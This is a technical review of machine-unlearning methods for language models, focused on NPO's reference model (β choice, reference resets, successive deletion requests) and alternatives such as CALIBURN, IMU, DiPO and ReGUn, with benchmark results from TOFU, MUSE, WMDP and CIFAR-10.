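A developer can loosen NPO's anchor by lowering β, or move it by periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the current model. Both changes keep the updates going for longer and bring NPO closer to gradient ascent (GA). They have nearly the same effect on a single answer but differ across a whole forget set, because a new reference erases the record of which answers training has already suppressed.

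No published experiment appears to compare a frozen reference with an updated one in unlearning. Updated references have mostly worked well in chatbot tuning, mathematics and image generation, but applying those results to NPO is an inference.

### Choosing β

NPO's gradient weight W falls to 0.01 once an answer's log-ratio has dropped by 5.3/β, which gives a rough way to choose β. If an answer has L tokens and the updates should fade after a drop of d in log-probability per token, then

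$$\beta\approx\frac{5.3}{L\,d}.$$

| Training text | Tokens | Where the updates should fade | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short TOFU answer | 20 | Probability per token falls from 0.99 to 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Long TOFU answer | 60 | Probability per token falls from 0.99 to 0.15 | 0.047 |
| Passage from a biomedical paper | 512 | Perplexity doubles | 0.015 |
| Passage from a book | 2,048 | Perplexity doubles | 0.004 |

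Yang and colleagues used β = 0.05 for both kinds of passage, which is over three times the table's value for papers and about thirteen times its value for books. One β also cannot suit answers of very different lengths. At β = 0.047, a 20-token answer would keep getting substantial updates until each token's probability was about 0.003.

The rule is only a starting point, because it ignores the retain term, the learning rate and the length of the run. In Yang and colleagues' sweep on question-answer pairs of about 30 tokens, the model forgot nothing at β = 0.2, although under the rule each token's probability should have been able to fall by nearly 60% before the updates faded.

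The best β may also depend on how much the forget and retain data overlap. Zhang and colleagues tuned β on a synthetic classification task and chose 1 when the forget and retain inputs came from different distributions, but 10 when they came from the same one. A tighter anchor makes sense with more overlap, since every change on forget data then also changes predictions on retain data. But they also chose a learning rate ten times higher in the second case, which may have offset some of the tightening.

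### Choosing the retain weight

The retain weight and β partly compensate for each other. At β = 0.1, if the retain gradient is a tenth as strong as the initial forget gradient, an answer's log-ratio stops falling at −29. Raising the retain weight fivefold raises that limit to −11, and lowering β to 0.037 moves it back. But once the retain gradient is as strong as the initial forget gradient, no value of β allows any forgetting. It therefore makes sense to first find a retain weight that protects the model's other abilities without blocking forgetting, and then adjust β.

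The best retain weight depends on the size of the forget set. In the 2024 TOFU sweeps by Zhang and colleagues, a weight of 5 was too high for forgetting 10% of the data but worked for 50%, and a weight of 12 worked for 90%. A larger forget set probably needs a larger weight partly because the run is longer. With 32 examples per batch, one pass over the forget set takes about 13 updates on the 10% task and 113 on the 90% task. The 90% task also leaves only 400 question-answer pairs to retain.

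The right weight also depends on the forget loss. Fan and colleagues, for example, searched much lower values for SimNPO than for NPO.

### What a reset does to NPO

Replacing the reference with a copy of the current model makes the two models' probabilities equal, so every log-ratio returns to 0 and every weight W returns to 1. Each answer's log-probability can then fall by roughly another 5.3/β before its updates nearly stop. If each reference is kept until that point, the log-probability after K periods is about 5.3K/β below its initial value.

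If the reference is reset to the current model after every step, the weight W is 1 at every update, and NPO is exactly gradient ascent (GA). The NPO loss is then (2/β) log 2 before every update, even though the model is changing.

The interval between resets sets a position between these extremes. Take one answer whose log-probability GA lowers by 1 per unit of time. The drop s over one interval of length τ satisfies

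$$e^{\beta s}+\beta s=1+2\beta\tau,$$

and each later interval repeats that drop. For β = 0.1 and a run of 1,000 units, this gives:

| Reset interval | Log-ratio at the end of each interval | Total change from the initial model | Average speed relative to GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | −53 | −53 | 5% |
| 500 | −46 | −91 | 9% |
| 100 | −29 | −290 | 29% |
| 10 | −7.9 | −792 | 79% |
| 1 | −0.98 | −975 | 98% |
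| GA | – | −1,000 | 100% |

Resetting the reference at any fixed interval keeps the average speed constant, so the distance from the initial model grows linearly with time. This removes NPO's main theoretical advantage, that the distance grows only logarithmically.

The extra movement from resets could help with long passages, but on short answers it would mostly cause over-forgetting. A total change of −53 in log-probability raises perplexity on a 512-token passage by only 11%, while −290 raises it by 76%. On a memorised 20-token answer, −53 is enough to lower the probability per token to 0.07, which is below the retrained model's average on TOFU.

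### Resets compared with a smaller β

Dividing β by K has the same overall effect on a single answer as running K periods at the original β, with the reference reset between periods. If each period lasts until W reaches 0.01, both lower the log-probability by 5.3K/β and take the same total time. With the smaller β, W declines once over the whole run, whereas with resets it starts each period at full strength and declines faster.

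Lowering β and resetting the reference have different effects when the forget set contains several answers. Suppose that at β = 0.1, the log-probability of one 20-token answer has fallen by 50 and that of another by only 5. Their weights are 0.013 and 0.76, so NPO concentrates on the second answer. Halving β brings the weights closer, to 0.15 and 0.88, but the second answer still gets more. Resetting the reference to the current model sets both weights to 1.

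After a reset, the answer that is already suppressed gets pushed down harder, because GA's gradient also contains the factor 1 − p, where p is a token's probability. If both answers started at 0.99 per token, this factor is about 0.92 for the suppressed answer and 0.23 for the other. A reset can therefore address the complaint that the anchor stops forgetting too early, but worsen the choice of which examples to push hardest.

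Resets may also disturb the optimiser. AdamW's running average of gradient sizes becomes small after a long period of weak gradients, so with default settings a sudden hundredfold increase in the gradient would produce steps more than six times the normal size. Clearing the optimiser's averages at each reset, or lowering the learning rate for a few steps, should limit this. The problem is smaller if a retain term has kept the overall gradient large.

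### Soft and hard updates in chatbot tuning

The standard reference for updating DPO's reference model is Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They tested two schedules. A hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the two models' weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

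Gorbatovski and colleagues base their argument for updating the reference on the curvature of the DPO loss. As the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one, both the gradient weight and the curvature shrink towards zero. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, which moves probability to text outside the training data. They hypothesise that a flat loss makes this hard to reverse, and that a new reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO gave some probability to sequences outside the data, and both kinds of update reduced it.

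On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft updates worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. Among hard updates at intervals from 32 to 1,024 steps, τ = 512 gave significant improvements on both a dialogue and a summarisation dataset. Reference updates were also tested with IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, win rates on summaries of Reddit posts improved by 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. On general chatbot benchmarks with Llama 3, the gains were 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO.

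Models with updated references wrote better replies than ordinary models at the same KL divergence from the initial model, so moving further from it does not alone explain these gains.

However, the curvature argument applies poorly to NPO. It is about keeping the preferred answer from losing probability, and NPO has no preferred answer. Unlearning also has to lower the probability of the training answers, so a drop is not in itself a sign of failure.

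The soft-update settings carry over even less well. With α = 0.6, the reference stays less than one step behind the current model. If a GA step lowers an answer's log-probability by 1 and β is 0.1, NPO's weight settles at about 0.97, which makes NPO almost the same as GA. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the steady weight to about 0.21, but the weight still never falls to zero.

### Fixed and moving targets

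Updating the reference also changes the training objective. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, using the KL-penalised reward from which DPO is derived. With a frozen reference, every round searches for the best model within a fixed distance of the initial one. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the penalty limits only how far the model moves in that round, so over many rounds it can keep moving towards the highest reward.

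The closed-form solution shows how quickly this adds up. For a reward R, the best model has probabilities proportional to π_ref e^{R/β}. If every round reaches that solution, then after K updated rounds

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K R(y)/\beta}.$$

Updating the reference to the current model after each of K rounds gives the same result as a single round with β divided by K. With a reward of −1 for an unwanted answer, 0 for all others and β = 0.1, each round divides the unwanted answer's odds by about 22,000. With a frozen reference, later rounds have the same optimum as the first.

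Xiong and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that solves mathematics problems by writing Python code. It trained for three rounds on its own solutions, with correct final answers preferred to wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, which covers more advanced topics:

| Reference | KL coefficient | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
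| Frozen | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

Updating the reference clearly helped at a coefficient of 0.1, but Xiong and colleagues report no run with a frozen reference below 0.1. Such a run would be an important comparison because, by the formula above, three updated rounds at 0.1 have the same target model as a frozen reference at 0.033. With updates, the smallest coefficient gave the largest gain in the first round and then fell behind, which they attribute to a loss of variety in the solutions the model generated for later rounds. NPO would not have this particular problem because its forget answers do not change between rounds.

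Updating the reference during training is likely to improve results on the training task at the expense of others. That can be a good trade in mathematics, where a higher share of correct answers is always better. In unlearning, the goal is to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, and that model still gives the forgotten answers some probability. If the reference keeps updating, training will eventually push their probability below that level.

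### Limiting how far the reference moves

One way to keep some of the benefit of updating the reference is to stop once it has moved a set distance. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this for image generators in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. When they instead replaced the reference every 32 steps without a limit, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suspect the reference had deteriorated and could no longer keep training stable.

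Their method estimates how far the reference has diverged from the initial model by comparing the two models' denoising errors on a small sample of preferred images. Once the divergence passes a threshold, the reference stays frozen near that point while training continues. They considered penalizing the trained model instead, but expected this to restrict exploration too much.

With this method, DPO's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78.8% of comparisons on average, up from 69.4%. KTO's win rate rose only from 74.2% to 75.3%. The method also changes how training treats different stages of image generation, so the limit on the reference accounts for only part of these gains.

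In NPO, limiting the reference updates would bring back the logarithmic slowdown. If the reference stops updating after an answer's log-probability has fallen by D, training on that answer nearly stops once the total drop reaches D + 5.3/β. Divergence on the forget set would be a poor trigger for stopping the reference updates, because unlearning is supposed to change the model there. Kang and colleagues measured divergence on images the model should still be able to produce, and the closest equivalent in unlearning is the retain set. With divergence measured there, reference updates would stop when other abilities began to suffer.

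*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), which uses a different objective from NPO, keeps the initial model as its reference, partly to prevent the reference from drifting.

### Errors that build up over rounds

If a round of training teaches the model something wrong, an updated reference carries the error into the next round's starting point. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured how this affects DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with the previous round's model as the reference, and swapped the preferred and dispreferred answers in a random share of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's:

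| Share of pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The model was still improving in the third round with clean labels, but with 10% of the labels wrong, it got worse after the second round, and its win rate on a different dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. These runs do not show how much of the decline comes from the reference, because each round also added newly mislabelled pairs and no run used a frozen reference.

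In a second set of runs, which gives better evidence, Fu and Xue built each new reference as a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far, and learned the weights from preference data. With 10% of the labels wrong, the third-round win rate rose from 59.7% to 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a plain average. Keeping earlier models in the reference therefore helped, although the benefit almost disappeared when half the labels were wrong.

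NPO treats every forget answer as dispreferred, so it has no preference labels to swap. The nearest equivalent of a wrong label is an ordinary word or phrase in a forget answer that the model should keep using. NPO lowers its probability along with that of the fact, and each reset of the reference would restore this effect to full strength. An averaged reference would be a compromise, because the earlier models in the average give the forget answers a higher probability and so keep W below 1.

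### Successive deletion requests

In practice, deletion requests arrive over time, and each new unlearning run usually starts from the model the previous run produced. *FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that simply repeating an unlearning method in this way often degrades a model quickly. The developer also has to choose between the original model and the latest one as the reference for each new request.

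This differs from resetting the reference on a single forget set. A new request brings new answers, so the weight on each answer fades only once, whichever reference the developer picks. The choice matters only if earlier requests have already changed the new answers' probabilities. Suppose they lowered the probability of each token in a 20-token answer from 0.99 to 0.5. At β = 0.1, the answer's starting weight is 0.41 with the original model as reference and 1 with the latest model. The original reference thus gives less weight to answers that the model has already partly forgotten by accident.

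Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, split the 5% TOFU task into five requests of two authors each. They applied each method with a retain term, in a single run per setting. The table shows utility after each request:

| Model | Method | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GA | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.159 |
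| Llama-3.2-1B | NPO | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SimNPO | 0.599 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.463 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GA | 0.667 | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NPO | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.456 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SimNPO | 0.667 | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 0.554 |

NPO degraded much less than GA, but on the larger model its utility fell by only 0.009 after the first request and by 0.092 after the fifth. The fading weight limits how far each answer's probability falls, but not the total damage from a series of requests. Removing the reference gave no consistent advantage, since SimNPO finished above NPO on the larger model and below it on the smaller one. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that SimNPO also lost 37% of its score on retained knowledge between the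 first and fourth requests on MUSE News.

Belieni and colleagues reduce the damage by changing the updates instead of the reference. For each layer, they store the main directions of its activations on earlier forget answers and remove those directions from every later update. With this change, NPO's final utility on the larger model rose from 0.456 to 0.571, but word overlap with the forgotten answers also rose, from 0.21 to 0.33. The two versions were tuned separately, which explains some of the difference, since they already differed after the first request, when there were no earlier answers to protect.

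One method for handling successive unlearning requests tries to keep the loss on each earlier request close to its value when that request ended. This only makes sense if the reference for that request never changes, according to the paper that proposes the method. At β = 0.1, an answer whose log-ratio has reached −50 has an NPO loss of about 0.13. Replacing the reference with the current model raises the loss to 13.9, although the model has not changed. A developer who updates the reference should therefore track forgetting with the log-ratio to the initial model or with a separate test.

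It is safer to keep the initial model as the reference in a retain KL term, even when the forget loss uses a newer one. NPO's forget loss uses the reference only for the probabilities of forget answers, so damage to the reference's other abilities does not affect that loss. A retain KL term compares the trained model with the reference on those other abilities, so if a developer replaces the reference with a damaged model, the term begins to preserve the damage.

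## Can something better suited replace the initial model as reference?

Several substitutes for the initial model outperformed NPO in the papers that introduced them. Most change which tokens or examples training weights most heavily. Only one gives the model a definite stopping point, and its published tests cover image classifiers, not language models.

### Would the retrained model be a better reference?

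Unlearning should make a model resemble one retrained without the forget set, but NPO measures progress from the initial model, which still knows that set. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* argues more generally that making a model worse on the forget set is different from making it behave as if it had never seen those examples.

The obvious substitute is the retrained model, but nobody has one outside a benchmark. Even with one as the reference, NPO would overshoot because its gradient does not vanish at the reference probability. At β = 0.1, a 20-token answer would still have a gradient weight of 1 when it reached the retrained model's probability of 0.15 per token, and the weight would fall to 0.01 only at about 0.01 per token. A better reference can therefore improve how NPO weights examples, but stopping at the right probability requires a different loss.

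### CALIBURN compares the model with itself

Yang and colleagues drop the second model and build the comparison from the current one. Their method, CALIBURN, has four steps:

1. Treat each token of a forget answer as a separate training example, and take its probability p under the current model.
2. Put 1 − p where NPO has the reference probability. This is the probability that the current model gives to all other tokens combined.
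3. Hold 1 − p constant while computing the gradient, then recompute it at the next step.
4. Average the loss over the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not count for more.

For an answer of L tokens, this gives

$$\ell=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{p_i}{1-\hat p_i}\Big)^{\beta}\right),\qquad w_i=\frac{\beta\,p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta}+(1-p_i)^{\beta}}.$$

The hat marks the constant, and w is the factor on each token's GA update. If the denominator were not held constant, the gradient would also pass through it and make each update 1/(1 − p) times as large, which is 100 times for a token with p = 0.99.

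The weight depends on the odds that the model produces the token, but not on the token's initial probability. The table compares this weight at β = 2 with the weight from a frozen reference, also applied token by token, as in TNPO. The last two columns include GA's factor of 1 − p.

| Token | Initial and current probability | Weight, frozen | Weight, CALIBURN | Total push, frozen | Total push, CALIBURN |
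|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never memorised | 0.10, 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Memorised, unchanged | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Memorised, half gone | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Memorised, nearly gone | 0.99, 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

With a frozen reference, training initially pushes 90 times as hard on the token the model never learned as on the memorised one. CALIBURN pushes about equally hard on both at first, then concentrates on tokens of intermediate probability. Yang and colleagues say their term directs effort to the tokens the model predicts most confidently, which is true of the weight but not of the whole update.

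CALIBURN mainly addresses the complaint about wrong examples. It does little to prevent unlearning from stopping too early on memorised tokens, because both weights reach 0.01 at a probability of about 0.07.

The comparison only works for single tokens. A whole answer usually has a probability close to 0, so 1 minus that probability would be close to SimNPO's constant of 1 for almost any answer.

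### What does the ablation isolate?

When Yang and colleagues put a frozen reference back into CALIBURN, the Harry Potter score rose from 0.74 to 21.16 and MMLU from 59.10 to 60.23.

CALIBURN's run used β = 1, which makes the weight p. Since p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, CALIBURN is then plain gradient descent on each token's probability, and nothing acts as a reference. If the frozen version also used β = 1, its weight was p/(p + p_ref), and CALIBURN's weight is p + p_ref times that. For a memorised token, this multiplier starts near 2 and falls to about 1. For a token whose probability starts at 0.1, the multiplier falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

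A factor of two on memorised tokens looks too small to explain the gap between 0.74 and 21.16, unless the frozen version needed more training, which it may have. The paper gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and ten epochs for CALIBURN but lists no settings for the two variants, so nothing indicates that Yang and colleagues tuned each one separately. The frozen version had lost only 0.2 points on MMLU, against 1.4 for CALIBURN, which left room for harder training. NPO's scores on these pairs also changed sharply with the learning rate.

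Tokens that the model never knew are another possible cause. The initial model scores only 40 on questions about the books, so the training pairs probably contain many such tokens. The frozen reference gives those at 0.1 five to ten times the weight that CALIBURN does. If the runs used AdamW, a uniform factor of two would matter little, which would make this explanation the more likely one.

The result shows that a frozen reference slowed forgetting under one recipe. It would take a sweep over learning rates for both versions to tell whether the reference also limits how much a model can forget for a given drop in MMLU score.

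### How much utility does CALIBURN cost?

On WMDP, with no retain data, CALIBURN brought both hazardous-knowledge scores near the guessing level of 25% but lost 6.7 points on MMLU in the biology run and 5.1 in the cybersecurity run. NPO kept more of its MMLU score but forgot far less. The table includes WGA and SatImp (a token-weighting scheme from Yang, Wang and colleagues), neither of which uses a reference model.

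| Method | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 63.70 | 58.10 | 44.00 | 58.10 |
| CALIBURN | 28.36 | 51.37 | 28.69 | 53.01 |
| WGA | 24.59 | 23.31 | 26.07 | 41.30 |
| SatImp | 24.27 | 26.27 | 29.79 | 52.99 |
| RMU with retain data | 31.89 | 57.18 | 26.93 | 57.81 |

CALIBURN has the best balance among the methods that don't use retain data, but RMU with retain data lost less than a point of MMLU on either task.

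WGA also computes its weights from the current model's confidence alone, so dropping the frozen reference cannot explain why CALIBURN did so much less damage than WGA. It may have helped that the WMDP runs applied the loss to only one token in sixteen and stopped after 1.8 epochs. Stopping time has a large effect on this task. A second epoch lowered SimNPO's biology score from 54.05 to 27.10 and its MMLU score from 56.11 to 47.37.

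The test on the Harry Potter books provides better evidence for the method, because three runs with a retain KL term ended with almost the same MMLU score, between 59.46 and 59.48. CALIBURN scored 0.00 on the Harry Potter questions, WGA 13.31 and NPO 33.62. When Yang and colleagues asked the questions inside their role-play prompt, WGA's score rose to 37.59 and CALIBURN's stayed at 0.00. General damage, as measured by MMLU, was almost equal, so CALIBURN must have been more selective.

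A score of zero probably indicates over-forgetting, though. The retrained model in MUSE's Harry Potter task still scored 28.90, because its guesses shared some words with the right answers.

Measurements of single tokens also suggest that CALIBURN is selective. In sample answers, it lowered the probability of fourteen tokens tied to the books by an average of 57%, and of fifteen ordinary words by an average of 10%. NPO lowered them by an average of 23% and 7%. The weight cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because "Snape" and "in" both start with probabilities above 0.99 and get nearly the same weight. Perhaps ordinary words lose less probability because they appear in many other contexts.

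Results also vary by model. On Mistral-NeMo, CALIBURN with a KL term scored zero on Harry Potter and lost 0.1 points on MMLU. On Qwen2.5-7B, CALIBURN without a KL term lost 5.2 points on MMLU, while SatImp forgot almost as much and lost only 1.7.

None of these scores measures resemblance to a retrained model. TOFU does, and there CALIBURN did worse than WGA. Yang and colleagues used Phi-1.5 with a retain loss:

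| Task | Method | Extraction strength, forgotten | Forget quality above 0.05 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | WGA | 0.008 | Yes | 0.525 |
| 1% | CALIBURN | 0.011 | Yes | 0.492 |
| 5% | WGA | 0.023 | Yes | 0.517 |
| 5% | CALIBURN | 0.017 | No | 0.417 |
| 10% | WGA | 0.033 | No | 0.516 |
| 10% | CALIBURN | 0.026 | No | 0.484 |

Utility before unlearning was 0.522. CALIBURN thoroughly removed the exact wording, but on the two larger tasks the resulting model was distinguishable from a retrained one. This is unsurprising, because 1 − p contains no information about what a retrained model would predict.

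CALIBURN used 12% less peak memory than NPO because it needs no second model. NPO could save most of that memory too by computing the reference log-probabilities once and storing them.

### Influence scores instead of log-ratios

Fan, Liang and colleagues replace NPO's weight and drop the comparison between models entirely. Their method, IMU (influence-guided machine unlearning), uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a developer removed one training example. The score of forget example i is

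$$s_i=\frac1N\,g_f^{\top}H^{-1}g_i,$$

where g_f is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_i is the gradient of the loss on that example, H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and N is the number of training examples. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the forget set, so the example supports what the model knows about the set as a whole.

IMU discards examples with negative scores, smooths the remaining scores (taking the square root worked slightly best), and rescales them to sum to 1. It then uses them as fixed weights on GA updates. Computing H for a whole network is impractical, so Fan, Liang and colleagues estimate the scores from the forget data, using only the last layer. In their test on a small image classifier, these scores ranked examples in almost the same order as full-network scores.

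This loss does not limit the updates. By default, each example's weight comes from the initial model and stays the same however far the example's probability falls. The paper's upper bound on the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for GA. The bound for NPO also grows this way, but only because the proof treats NPO's example weights as fixed. In practice, IMU stays near the initial model because the runs are short and update only the last layer.

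IMU needs no data beyond the forget set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the task was to forget one whole class:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on retained images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 99.7% | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| NPO | 0.2% | 91.6% | 85.8% |
| IMU | 0.2% | 98.9% | 93.4% |

Most of IMU's advantage may come from not updating the other layers. When Fan, Liang and colleagues let IMU update the whole network, test accuracy fell from 92.8% to 61.6%. The choice of how to weight the images had a smaller effect. With the other settings unchanged, weighting each image by its loss, a measure of confidence, gave a test accuracy of 87.3%, and weighting by influence scores gave 92.9%.

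They also found that training on only the 5% of images with the highest scores was enough to forget the class, with slightly better test accuracy. This suggests much of the usual effort is unnecessary. A comparison with a random 5% would be useful, though, because changing one class's output in the last layer affects every image in the class.

IMU was much less effective at forgetting scattered individual images, where a good choice of examples ought to matter more. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, accuracy on those images was 98.6% after IMU and 98.7% after NPO. The retrained model's accuracy was 94.3%, so neither method had made the model forget much.

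On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-3B, IMU kept slightly more utility than NPO (0.33 against 0.28) but left the forget answers more likely (0.09 against 0.06). PrivLeak was −83 for IMU and 80 for NPO, so IMU under-forgot about as much as NPO over-forgot. SimNPO had a PrivLeak much closer to zero, at −12, and a utility of 0.35. The paper acknowledges that the frozen layers may still hold information that an attacker could extract.

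### Preferences between next-token distributions

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the initial model in the loss but adds the preferred option that NPO lacks. Its method, DiPO, constructs preferred and dispreferred next-token probabilities from the current model's own scores, so nobody with knowledge of the subject has to write a good alternative answer for every forget question.

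At each position in an answer, DiPO selects the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5% of the vocabulary. Subtracting a multiple of their scores from the model's output gives a flatter "forgetting" distribution, and adding it gives a sharper "memory" distribution. Suppose the next token of the true answer has a score of 10 and a plausible alternative has 6, so the true token is about 55 times as likely. With a multiple of 0.5, it is about 7 times as likely under the forgetting distribution and 400 times as likely under the memory distribution. DiPO treats the forgetting distribution as preferred on forget data and the memory distribution as preferred on retain data.

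Qin and colleagues write the loss with four KL divergences, but it simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_t\sum_z\big(\pi_w(z)-\pi_l(z)\big)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\right),$$

where π_w and π_l are the preferred and dispreferred distributions, t runs over the positions in the answer, and z runs over the vocabulary. This is DPO with each answer's log-ratio replaced by an average over all possible next tokens. The initial model is still the anchor. Every answer starts with the same weight, and the weight shrinks as the current model moves away from the initial one in the preferred direction.

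DiPO changes where the lost probability goes. Under NPO, the squeezing effect moves most of it to the most likely alternative. DiPO changes the scores in proportion to π_w − π_l, and because π_w is flatter than the model's own output, more alternatives gain probability. But DiPO rebuilds both distributions from the current model at every step, so the target keeps moving and the model never reaches it.

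DiPO needs a retain set but no invented answers or additional model. Its TOFU results beat NPO's, though the forget loss alone does not account for the gain:

| Forget loss | Retain loss | 5%: forget quality | 5%: utility | 10%: forget quality | 10%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Plain | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| DiPO | DiPO | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| DiPO | Plain | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.65 |
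| NPO | DiPO | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

When paired with the same plain retain loss, DiPO's forget loss gave lower forget quality than NPO's, and it failed the test completely on the 10% task. Its utility was higher, so a smaller retain weight might have closed the gap. The full method's lead on the 10% task is also smaller than the p-values of 0.86 and 0.45 suggest. With 400 questions, they correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.04 and 0.06 between the cumulative distributions, a difference of about seven questions. Qin and colleagues took these scores from the epoch with the highest forget quality, as Zhang and colleagues had done for NPO.

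On MUSE News, DiPO protected retained knowledge much better than NPO but left nearly as many of the unwanted facts in place:

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| NPO + retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| DiPO | 31.7 | 53.2 | 98.1 | 51.5 |

Handling probabilities more carefully on the trained passages did not help the model forget the facts when questions phrased them differently.

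### Held-out data as a target

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* introduces ReGUn, a method for image classifiers that keeps the initial model as the reference but runs it on held-out images instead of the images to be forgotten. For each batch of forget images, ReGUn draws a batch with the same number of images from each class, none of which were used to train the initial model. The target q is the average of the frozen initial model's output probabilities on these held-out images. Training then minimises KL(q‖p) on the forget images, where p is the current model's output, plus an ordinary classification loss on retained images.

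The gradient of this forget loss with respect to the model's scores is p − q. It is zero when the model's output p matches the target q, and it changes sign if the model overshoots. The loss therefore has a stopping point, which NPO lacks, and the position of that point does not depend on β.

The initial model still contains what it learned from the forget set, which could affect its predictions on other images. The paper argues that averaging over unseen images removes most of this effect. A comparison using the retrained model as the source of q supported this for randomly chosen forget images.

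ReGUn requires more data than NPO. It needs a retain set and labelled images that the developer kept out of the original training, about 10% of the available pool in these experiments. The baselines do not include NPO, so the closest comparison is with GA plus a retain loss. These are the results for forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The last column averages the distance from the retrained model over four scores, the three shown and accuracy on retained images:

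| Model | Accuracy, forget set | Test accuracy | Membership attack | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.3 | 93.8 | 50.2 | 0 |
| Initial | 100.0 | 94.3 | 59.5 | 3.9 |
| GA + retain loss | 99.3 | 93.0 | 59.1 | 3.7 |
| AMUN | 94.6 | 92.0 | 52.6 | 1.5 |
| ReGUn | 96.7 | 90.6 | 51.0 | 2.0 |

A membership-attack score of 50 means the attack does no better than chance. ReGUn almost reached that level but lost over three points of test accuracy. AMUN, which trains on slightly altered images that the model misclassifies, came closer to the retrained model overall. ReGUn had the smallest average gap when forgetting 1% or 50% of the images.

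The lost accuracy may come from giving every forget image in a batch the same target, q. If the batch contains equal numbers from ten classes, q is close to 10% for each class, although a retrained model would be confident about most of these images. The retain loss has to counteract that push towards uncertainty. A separate target for each class would be closer to a retrained model's predictions.

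Language models have no fixed set of classes to average over, so the method would need another way to find comparable unseen examples. On TOFU, a developer could invent new authors, ask the initial model where they were born or which prizes they won, and use its next-token probabilities as the target for the authors to be forgotten. Such questions are easy to write because TOFU's authors all have similar biographies. A chapter of a novel, however, has no obvious unseen counterpart that matches it position by position.
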